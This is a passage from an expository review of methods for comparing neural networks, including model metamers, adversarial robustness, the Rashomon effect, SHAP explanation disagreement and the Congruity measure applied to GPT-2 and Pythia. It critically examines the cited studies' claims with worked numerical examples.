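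This separated models that ordinary images might not have. In an interview about the work, published by Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, a researcher explains that purely discriminative models, which go straight from image to label, couldn't account for people's judgements of ambiguous images. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the same difficulty in telling models of hearing apart. Standard and adversarially robust networks predicted people's brain responses to natural sounds almost identically, so the researchers synthesised sounds on which the predictions would differ.

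A deliberate search is therefore better than an average over arbitrary images for finding out whether two networks ever disagree. Finding out which pairs are more similar requires a more graded measure, such as how much an image has to change before the networks disagree about it. Nanda and colleagues measured this too, using the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and changed images. The average distance was about 8.6 for two ordinary networks and 16 to 17 for two adversarially trained ones.

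They take this as support for STIR, since the pair with the higher score was harder to separate. But the order reverses in the mixed pair, where the direction with the lower STIR score (0.405) needed a change of 19.3 and the direction with the higher score (0.509) needed only 7.4. The size of the change needed may depend largely on how easily the target network's representation moves, and adversarial training is meant to make it move less.

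### Do robust networks converge?

In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that adversarially robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations, whatever their architecture or starting weights. Their slogan was "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". If so, researchers could apply what they learned from one robust network to the rest. Their evidence came from ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA.

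Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim on three image datasets, with up to seven architectures and five levels of robustness. They also made altered images by inversion, but started from a photograph of a different class instead of random pixels. The result still looked almost exactly like the starting photograph for an ordinary network, but contained recognisable parts of the target for a robust one. When the target was a fish, the images for two robust networks gained its fins and texture but not its dark background, which suggests that these networks made little use of the background.

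As networks became more robust, they agreed more often on these inverted images but less often on ordinary ImageNet photographs. So more robust networks respond to more similar features, but this doesn't make them give the same answers.

Some of the fall in agreement is probably due to lower accuracy. Making ResNet-50 highly robust reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%, and two networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the networks could still have agreed much more than they did at that accuracy. They also acknowledge that agreement rose relative to the range of agreement possible at each level of accuracy, though they consider the bottom of that range unrealistic.

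They compared the representations just before the final classifier, using CKA and three other measures, to find where the disagreement came from. On ImageNet, representations became more similar with robustness by all four measures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, only one of the four showed a significant trend for ordinary images. The convergence Jones and colleagues found therefore isn't an artefact of CKA, but it may depend on the dataset.

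More surprisingly, by three of the four measures, the most robust ImageNet networks had more similar representations on photographs where their predictions disagreed. This suggested that the disagreement came from the classifier, the last layer, which turns the representation into a label. Klabunde and colleagues replaced each network's classifier with a new one trained on the same representations. The new classifiers were less accurate but agreed with one another more, except in some pairs involving ResNet-18. Lower accuracy therefore can't fully explain why the original networks disagreed.

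Two networks can apparently extract much the same information from a photograph but weigh it differently. They would then look alike on a test of shared invariance even though their answers differ.

### Comparing networks with people

Researchers can also use model metamers to compare a network with a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and changed it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or sound. They kept a metamer only if the match was far better than for random pairs of natural examples and the network put the metamer and the original in the same class.

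They then asked people to identify the metamers, not to judge whether they looked identical to the originals, since a person might notice a difference that doesn't affect what the object is. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should still recognise a metamer of a dog as a dog.

People sorted image metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those from early layers well but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, which mostly looked like noise. All ten ordinary networks in the main experiments showed this pattern, even though several ranked near the top of a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, where people picked a word from 793 options. Metamers from networks trained without labels also became unrecognisable, so the cause isn't simply that classifiers learn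 only what their labels require. These unrecognisable metamers are an extreme form of excessive invariance.

Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size didn't. But more robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two versions of the AlexNet network were equally robust, yet people recognised one version's metamers far more easily.

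Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50 but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across all the networks and layers, metamers that were harder for people to recognise were also harder for other networks.

This suggests that much of the difference between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks, not from a way of seeing that networks share and people lack. It also suggests that adversarial training reduces these quirks rather than replacing them with others, because other networks had less trouble with the new metamers.

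People might have quirks of their own. Feather and colleagues couldn't check, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal responses. They argue that quirks aren't inevitable, since changes to a network's training and architecture reduced them. *MAME* describes a different kind of search for metamers, guided by people's perceptual feedback.

A network can also pass this test without processing images as people do. Feather and colleagues note that a network which merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the original images. A failure is more informative, since it shows that the network has discarded something people need to recognise the object.

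### The images depend on the search

Any photograph has many metamers, and the search method determines which ones a study finds. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that this is why earlier studies disagreed about whether networks ignore the same things as people. Some studies added a term to the search that favoured smooth, natural-looking images, which made even ordinary networks seem fairly similar to people. Studies without this term found little in common between the two.

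Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues then added an opposite term that pushed the image to look as different from the original as possible. With this term, every network they tested, including the adversarially trained ones, appeared to share almost nothing with human perception. As with STIR, they recommend the plain search for comparing networks because it isn't biased towards either result.

People saw an altered image produced by the plain search and judged whether it looked more like the original photograph or the noise from which the search had started. They chose the photograph 93.2% to 99.5% of the time for three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but only 0% to 5.3% of the time for three ordinary ones. The ordinary networks' images evidently still looked like the starting noise, since people should have split about evenly if the images had looked like neither option.

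An altered image can easily look more like a photograph than like noise. In a stricter test, people had to match each altered image to one of three similar photographs. They succeeded 87.8% to 97.1% of the time for the adversarially trained networks, compared with 33% for guessing. Results on CIFAR-10 varied more. People chose the photograph over the noise 98.7% of the time for an adversarially trained DenseNet121, but only 38.8% for an adversarially trained VGG16.

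### Matching several networks at once

If a network's own quirks make its metamers unrecognisable, a metamer that matches several networks should be easier to recognise, because the networks will have few quirks in common. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by matching one image to three or four networks. They adjusted the image for ten steps to match one network, then ten for the next, for 40,000 steps in total.

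Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, behaved as expected. Late-layer metamers for a single network were unrecognisable, but those for a group of convolutional networks showed the original object. Networks outside the group recognised 41.9% of the group's late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the earlier experiments.

Vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from across the whole image, gave different results. Groups of ordinary transformers produced poor late-layer metamers. Groups of robust transformers produced images that looked very natural, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers may preserve an image's overall texture but lose fine details that convolutional networks need.

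They didn't test this explanation, and they judged the images with other networks and automatic measures of image quality instead of human participants. Still, the transformer result is useful because it shows that a metamer can look natural without containing the features that other networks use.

### Metamers for graph networks

The same method works outside vision and hearing. A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite one another, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links fixed and searched for new features that produced the same first-layer activations as the originals.

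On the Cora dataset, a standard graph network gave 96.4% of items the same label as before, although the cosine similarity between the old and new features was only 0.114. Across six architectures and three datasets of this kind, the networks kept at least 93% of their labels, while the similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.43.

Some of what Xu and colleagues call excessive invariance is unavoidable. When an input has more features than a layer has units, some directions of change must leave the layer's activations unchanged to first order, as in a classifier that turns 784 pixels into ten probabilities. As expected, networks with wider layers were less invariant. A low similarity score also doesn't show that the network ignored anything important, since many of the features may have been irrelevant to the label. Xu and colleagues compared the networks with human intuition but didn't test people.

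Changing the links, by contrast, preserved only about 80% of the labels, even though the altered graphs were almost identical to the originals by a standard measure of structure. Xu and colleagues conclude that these networks have no structural metamers, though failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

They also tried to test whether different graph networks share invariances by retraining each network on metamers made with the others and measuring its accuracy on the original test data. They describe one architecture's metamers as "completely impairing" another network, but the lowest accuracy they report is 71.1%, compared with 75.8% to 78.4% for training on the original data. The test also can't show whether the networks ignored the same changes before retraining, because it measures whether a network can learn from another's metamers.

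### General tendencies and particular pairs

A network can score well as the target in these tests simply because it ignores many changes to its input. Model A scores well when Model B is the reference. To judge whether two networks are especially alike, we need to know how each scores when paired with other networks.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, made this comparison for models that predict brain activity. Each model uses features from an image classifier to predict responses in one person's visual cortex, measured by a brain scanner. There were 1,280 models, one for each combination of 80 classifiers, eight people and two brain areas.

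Ono and colleagues grouped the classifiers into 15 families by architecture. For each target photograph, they made one metamer per family, which had to preserve the predictions of every model in that family. This gave 9,000 metamers, which they showed to the models in every family. They scored each change in prediction on a scale where 0 meant no change and 1 meant a change as large as the average difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs, though scores could in principle exceed 1.

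The average change was 0.087 within the family used to make the metamer and 0.413 in other families. The models therefore responded to many changes that another family ignored, even though all of them predicted the same kind of brain response.

Ono and colleagues then split the transfer score from family F to family G into four parts, where a higher score means a smaller change:

> T(F, G) = μ + r(F) + c(G) + R(F, G)

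The overall average is μ. r(F) measures how well F's metamers work on other families in general, and c(G) measures how well G's predictions hold up under other families' metamers. R(F, G) is the remainder for that pair.

The general tendencies accounted for 90.7% of the differences between the two directions, measured by squared size. For instance, other families' predictions held up well under VGG's metamers, but VGG's predictions held up relatively poorly under theirs. MobileNet showed the reverse.

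Pair-specific relationships were consistent but weak. When Ono and colleagues predicted scores for photographs they had held back, allowing for general tendencies cut the error from 0.085 to 0.060. Adding pair-specific terms lowered it only slightly further, to 0.056. A high transfer score is therefore poor evidence of a special similarity between two families unless we know how well each scores with the other families.

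The general tendencies may reflect the design of the experiment, because some families contained one model and others as many as 15. A metamer that must satisfy many models is less able to depend on any one model's quirks, as the results from Lukas and colleagues suggest, so it may transfer better for that reason alone. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the test with families of equal size. Their results also cover only the models' predictions, since they didn't show the metamers to people or measure anyone's brain response to them.

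### Different steps can have the same invariances

If changing an input doesn't alter a network's representation of it, nothing computed from that representation can depend on the change. If the same change alters a second network's representation, the second representation contains information that the first has lost. This is stronger evidence that the networks differ than a mismatch between their attribution maps, because it doesn't depend on a method for assigning credit.

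But the other network may not use that information. Model B keeps the smaller number but answers "yes" or "no" from the larger one alone. To find out whether the extra information matters, we have to check whether changing it can change the answer.

Shared invariances are weaker evidence of shared reasoning, because different calculations can discard exactly the same information. For example, there are several ways to find the larger of two numbers:

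> max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|) / 2

A network could use either formula. Their outputs are always equal, so any metamer for one is also a metamer for the other, but their intermediate steps differ. Matching metamers at an earlier layer might reveal the difference, if the networks have layers we can sensibly compare.

Many of the metamers are also unlike any of the networks' training images. Two networks could respond differently to an image that looks like noise and still use the same features to recognise a real dog. Ono and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for more natural images. The robust transformers' metamers looked natural, and other networks still often misclassified them, which is some evidence that the differences aren't confined to images that look like noise.

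## Do models that give the same answers give them for the same reasons?

A label-preserving perturbation can expose a difference between two models even if neither changes its answer. Model A scores an input by the larger of its two numbers, and a third model, Model C, scores it by their average. Both answer "yes" when their score is at least 0.5.

| Input | Model A's score | Model A's gradient | Model C's score | Model C's gradient |
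|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.7) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.74, 0.76) | 0.76 | (0, 1) | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Models A and C both answer "yes" to both inputs. Changing from one input to the other shifts all of Model A's credit from x₁ to x₂ but leaves Model C's equal weighting unchanged, so the two models must use different rules.

Comparing the models' answers might never show this. They disagree only when the larger of x₁ and x₂ is at least 0.5 and the average is below 0.5, as at (0.8, 0.1). If x₁ and x₂ are always on the same side of 0.5 in the data, the models agree on every example.

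### The Rashomon effect

On many datasets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened.

There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictor variables from 30, and Breiman notes that many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. His three example equations share almost no variables. Neural networks behave similarly. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

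Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the Rashomon effect to noise in the data. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, complex models do worse on new examples, so people choose among simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Rudin expects the effect to be weaker in tasks like image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

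*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes models that are equally accurate but "process information in the data in substantially different ways". Equally accurate models don't always give the same answers, because they can make mistakes on different examples.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difference. They trained networks in groups of 100 and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a margin of at most three percentage points of the best.

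For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of these networks predicted different classes. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so a typical pair disagreed much less often. Rudin may still be right that noisier problems have more good models, but image classification clearly has many too.

Apicella and colleagues compared the top features in the attribution maps of pairs of networks that gave an image or record the same class. On three datasets of numerical features, the top features generally overlapped less between networks with different starting weights than between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The source of randomness mattered less on images.

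Varying the starting weights also tended to produce fewer near-best networks on the numerical datasets, but those networks differed more in their predictions and explanations. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how differently they work. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap between attribution maps doesn't prove that models use different mechanisms.

### Same predictions, different attributions

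*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the explanations of models that agree. It calls two models prediction-equivalent on a dataset if they give the same answer for every input in it. To compare their explanations for one input, it ranks the features by each model's SHAP values and calculates Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings have a ρ of 1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

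A ρ below 0.5 counts as substantial disagreement. Thackshanaramana calls this the "Explanation Lottery" because the explanation people receive depends on which of the agreeing models someone deployed.

The experiment used 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. Thackshanaramana trained five models on each, with three random seeds. Four of the models combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest), and the fifth, logistic regression, is linear. The comparison covered only the test examples on which all five agreed, on average 68.3% of the total. This condition is weaker than the paper's definition because the models agreed on those examples but not on whole datasets.

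ρ was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models but 0.415 between a tree model and the linear one. The models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, but had none in common in 8.0%.

XGBoost and logistic regression made the same income predictions for 200 people in a census dataset. XGBoost usually gave the most weight to marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression gave the most weight to education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination might flag logistic regression but not XGBoost. But recording someone as a husband or wife also reveals their sex, so the models may have used some of the same information through different columns.

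A further experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average ρ | Share with ρ below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that a model's class determines its explanation. This fits the results for the tree and linear models, but two neural networks disagreed almost as much as models from different classes. Thackshanaramana attributes this disagreement to randomness in training and acknowledges that the paper's theory doesn't cover it. The attribution is consistent with what Apicella and colleagues found for starting weights.

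That theory starts from the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model:

> SHAP value of feature j = wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the model's weight for the feature. The credit for one feature can depend on the value of another in a tree model, but not in a linear model. If education raises income mainly for people with work experience, a tree model can give education more credit for an experienced worker than for a beginner. Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't remove this difference between the models as long as features interact in this way.

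However, SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same SHAP values, no matter how different their internals were. The earlier program that reads x₂ only when x₁ is below 0.5 always gives the same answer as Model A, so SHAP explanations of those answers would be identical. When two models' SHAP values differ, the models must differ in the scores behind their answers or in how they treat other inputs, unless the difference comes from how the values were calculated.

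Some of the measured difference between tree models and logistic regression may come from the explanation methods rather than the models. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two can differ in how they handle absent features and in which score they explain. With LIME, which treats every model the same way, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078 on five datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP in the main experiment. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a linear approximation to every model, which would hide some real differences, but the use of two SHAP algorithms could also explain it.

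The paper's central result also looks stronger than it is. When Thackshanaramana trained two XGBoost models on the same data with different random seeds, their ρ was exactly 1.000, compared with an average of 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings, which the main study used, don't use random sampling, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. The average of 0.676 between different tree models is a better baseline.

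A change in the top feature doesn't always mean a low ρ, either. For one defendant whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave the most to age. The paper reports a ρ of 0.30 for this case, but the weights it prints give about 0.66 across the six named features, which would not count as a substantial disagreement by the paper's threshold.

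### Do different explanations predict different behaviour?

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested whether such disagreements are reflected in the models' behaviour. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict ratings of red wine, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine, all based on decision trees.

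When two models had different top features according to SHAP, Spieker and colleagues changed those features and checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own. The top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. In those cases, at least one model failed the check 76% of the time for houses and 66% for wine. If each model had an even chance of passing, about 75% of pairs would fail, because both models have to pass. For houses, the difference in SHAP explanations was therefore almost no help in predicting how the models would respond.

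Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the disagreements are artefacts of the explanation method. But SHAP and this check measure different things, so a SHAP ranking can fail the check and still be correct about what SHAP measures. For example, at (0.8, 0.7), with absent inputs set to zero, Model C's SHAP values are 0.40 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂, even though the model is equally sensitive to both.

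An explanation method can also make models look more alike than they are. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every model and input. That feature may really dominate, or LIME may hide differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues do not settle which.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated data with known relationships and trained many equally accurate models. When the models' explanations agreed, they were more likely to describe the true relationships, whereas agreement in predictions was less informative. But agreement between explanations is evidence about the data, not about whether each explanation is faithful to its model. If one model has unusual reasons for its answers, a faithful explanation of it will disagree with the rest.

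### When a perturbation works on both models

Suppose a perturbation changes one model's rationale but not its answer. If it also changes a second model's rationale, does that mean the two models reason alike?

We need to know whether the second model kept its answer. The transfer tests by Ivankay and colleagues didn't require it to. If the model kept its answer, we can conclude that both rationales, as we measured them, are sensitive to this change, but not that the models use the same rule.

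Models A and C show why. Moving from (0.8, 0.7) to (0.74, 0.76) changes their SHAP values as follows:

| Model | SHAP values before | SHAP values after |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger number) | (0.45, 0.35) | (0.37, 0.39) |
| Model C (average) | (0.40, 0.35) | (0.37, 0.38) |

The perturbation makes x₂ overtake x₁ as the top-ranked input in both models. It therefore transfers perfectly if we compare only the top-ranked input, even though one model takes the larger number and the other takes the average. If we compare gradients instead, it doesn't transfer at all.

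A perturbation can also transfer because it changed the meaning of the input, or because the explanation method is fragile for both models. Random noise alone can disrupt many gradient maps, so two disrupted maps needn't have a common cause inside the models.

A second explanation method can help detect this kind of fragility, as it can with a single model. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) cites earlier evidence that attacks on one explanation method don't transfer well to others, and proposes averaging several methods partly for that reason.

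Some perturbations can transfer between two models just because both are good at the same task. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves this for adversarial examples, under certain assumptions about how the data arise. The theorem gives a minimum probability that one small perturbation will fool two classifiers. This minimum is only 2δ lower than for a single classifier, where δ is a limit on how often the two disagree. If each makes mistakes on 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, so the minimum falls by at most four percentage points. The theorem concerns predictions rather than explanations, but it holds even if the classifiers work differently inside.

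In other cases, transfer may reflect a real similarity between models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transferred unusually well, and suggested that this training makes different models learn similar features. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared four image classifiers and found that adversarial examples transferred better when the models' explanation maps were more consistent. All four classifiers belong to the Inception family, so their similar architectures may explain both the consistent maps and the transfer.

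Models that share data or architecture may also share reasoning, because similar training can lead them to learn the same rule. But similar training can also give them the same weakness while they use different rules, and we can't tell from a successful transfer which happened.

A transfer is stronger evidence that two models share a rule when transfers are rare between models that use different rules. Suppose perturbations transfer 80% of the time between models that share a rule and 60% of the time between models that don't. Seeing one transfer then multiplies the odds of a shared rule by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. If perturbations transferred only 10% of the time between models with different rules, one transfer would multiply the odds by 8.

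To estimate these rates, researchers need pairs of models whose rules they already know. Neither TextExplanationFooler nor MATCHA included such pairs in its tests. The evidence would also be more convincing if credit moved from the same feature to the same other feature in both models, since two maps can change a lot in unrelated ways.

A failed transfer can also mislead, because an attack that finds the exact point where one model's explanation changes can easily miss the corresponding point in another. A model that scores inputs by the larger of x₁ and x₂ + 0.03 uses almost the same rule as Model A. The tiny step from (0.751, 0.750) to (0.750, 0.751) flips Model A's gradient, but the new model's gradient depends only on x₂ at both points. The larger step from (0.8, 0.7) to (0.74, 0.76) flips both models' gradients.

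### Changing the model instead of the input

STIR avoids attribution methods by comparing how two networks' representations respond to changed inputs. Sun and Toneva (2026) also compare representations in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, but they change the networks rather than the inputs. They want to find out whether two models follow the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is.

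Sun and Toneva call an algorithm that explains a model's behaviour on a task an interpretation, and any model it explains an implementation. Several algorithms can fit the same network, so comparing one explanation of each model may not show whether the models give their answers for the same reasons. Sun and Toneva instead define two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that they explain the same models.

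Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so researchers generate a sample. They create each variant by altering or removing components that don't affect the model's behaviour on the task. The variant should follow the same algorithm with different activations. This amounts to a label-preserving perturbation of the model itself.

Their algorithm, Congruity, compares the variants of two models. Each round works like this:

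1. Make two variants of each model and record their representations of the same inputs.
2. Take one variant of the first model. Add a point if it is at least as similar to the first model's other variant as it is to a variant of the second model.
3. Do the same with the models' roles reversed.

After n rounds with a total of s points, the score is:

> Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models share an algorithm, we shouldn't be able to tell their variants apart. Each comparison is then like a coin toss, so the average score per round, s/n, is 1 and Congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar to each other than to the other model's variants, every round earns two points and Congruity is 0. If they are more similar 90% of the time, s/n is 1.8 and Congruity is 0.2.

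The formula can miss differences between the two models' variants because it adds the two comparisons together before measuring how far they are from chance. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, while the second model's vary so much that each is closer to the first model's variants than to the others from its own model. The first comparison always earns a point and the second never does, which gives one point per round and a perfect score of 1, even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal the difference.

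### Testing Congruity on known algorithms

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, which works because a sorted list with a repeated number has two odd or two even numbers in a row. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

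Researchers turned each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it to carry out the same steps as the original. The variants had two to six layers and widely varying widths. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would barely distinguish them.

Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms. A score of 0.01 means that variants of the same algorithm were more similar to each other than to variants of the other algorithm about 99.5% of the time. The 0.43 average seems to include each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself, so scores between different sorting algorithms were probably lower. Still, the method detected both a broad similarity among the sorting algorithms and differences between them.

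This is a good test because the right answers are known. It is also an easy one, since all the variants of an algorithm learned to match the same hand-coded transformer. Two networks that arrived at the same algorithm independently might have less similar representations.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then tried Congruity on ordinary language models doing indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "John gave the drink to" with the other person's name. Earlier researchers had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of various sizes use a different one.

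The researchers made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those produced by a sentence in which the two names had swapped places. They compared representations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between the two. If variants of the same model were more similar than variants of different models at least half the time in every comparison, these scores mean this was true in about 64% of cases within the first family, 54% within the second and 94% between families.

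The high scores within families are impressive because the models range from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B, at least for this task.

The low score between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and architecture as well as their circuits, and any of these differences could make their representations less alike. As with transfer, a better test would include models from different families that use the same algorithm, and models from the same family that use different ones. Pythia-160M also scored higher with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, exceptions that Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain.

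Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. They compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48, far higher than the 0.13 for GPT-2 and Pythia doing the same task. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the set-ups differ, and two tasks in one model may score highly simply because they share its representations. Within this experiment, Congruity was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which fits the idea that predicting these tokens depends more on grammar.

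### What a Congruity score depends on

Congruity requires some knowledge of each model's circuit. Sun and Toneva point out that researchers don't need the smallest possible circuit, only a list of components they can change without affecting the model's behaviour, which is much easier to find. But two components can be redundant, so that removing either one makes no difference but removing both does. Model A has this redundancy at (0.8, 0.7), where either input alone is enough for a "yes". A list made by testing components one at a time could therefore produce variants that no longer work like the original. Published circuits can also fail on particular inputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for this task in GPT-2 small.

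The score also depends on how we measure similarity. Sun and Toneva check how accurately a linear transformation can turn one model's representations into the other's, and vice versa. The result can depend on which inputs we choose. Consider two networks that find the larger of two numbers with the formulas given earlier:

| Formula | Intermediate values |
|---|---|
| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
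| (x₁ + x₂ + \|x₁ − x₂\|) / 2 | x₁ + x₂ and \|x₁ − x₂\| |

If x₁ is the larger number in every test input, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and |x₁ − x₂| both equal x₁ − x₂. We can then convert either network's pair of values into the other's exactly, using only addition and multiplication by constants. If x₂ is sometimes larger, we can't, because the ReLU is zero on those inputs and loses the size of the difference. Whether the two networks look identical therefore depends on the test inputs.

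Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far representations can be trusted. Let d_interp be the distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations, and d_repr the distance between the models' representations. Leaving out some smaller terms for imperfect representations and for differences in the models' outputs, their results are:

> d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr
>
> d_interp ≥ d_repr / (Lip + 1)

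κ₁ and κ₂ measure how different two implementations of the same interpretation can be. Lip measures how sharply a representation can change when the circuit changes slightly. If an algorithm has very different implementations, κ is large, and similar representations don't guarantee similar algorithms. If Lip is large, very different representations may come from nearly equivalent algorithms. Sun and Toneva describe representation similarity as "necessary and sufficient" for interpretive equivalence, but these bounds support that only when κ, Lip and the omitted terms are small.

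Finally, researchers have to choose how detailed an interpretation should be. Any two models with the same outputs are equivalent if the interpretation treats the whole model as a single step, but almost no two are if it includes every weight. In Congruity, researchers set this level when they choose which components to alter, before they calculate a score. The six list-checking algorithms are all the same at the level of "detect whether the list is complete", four are the same at the level of "sort, then check", and no two are the same if the interpretation also includes how they check.
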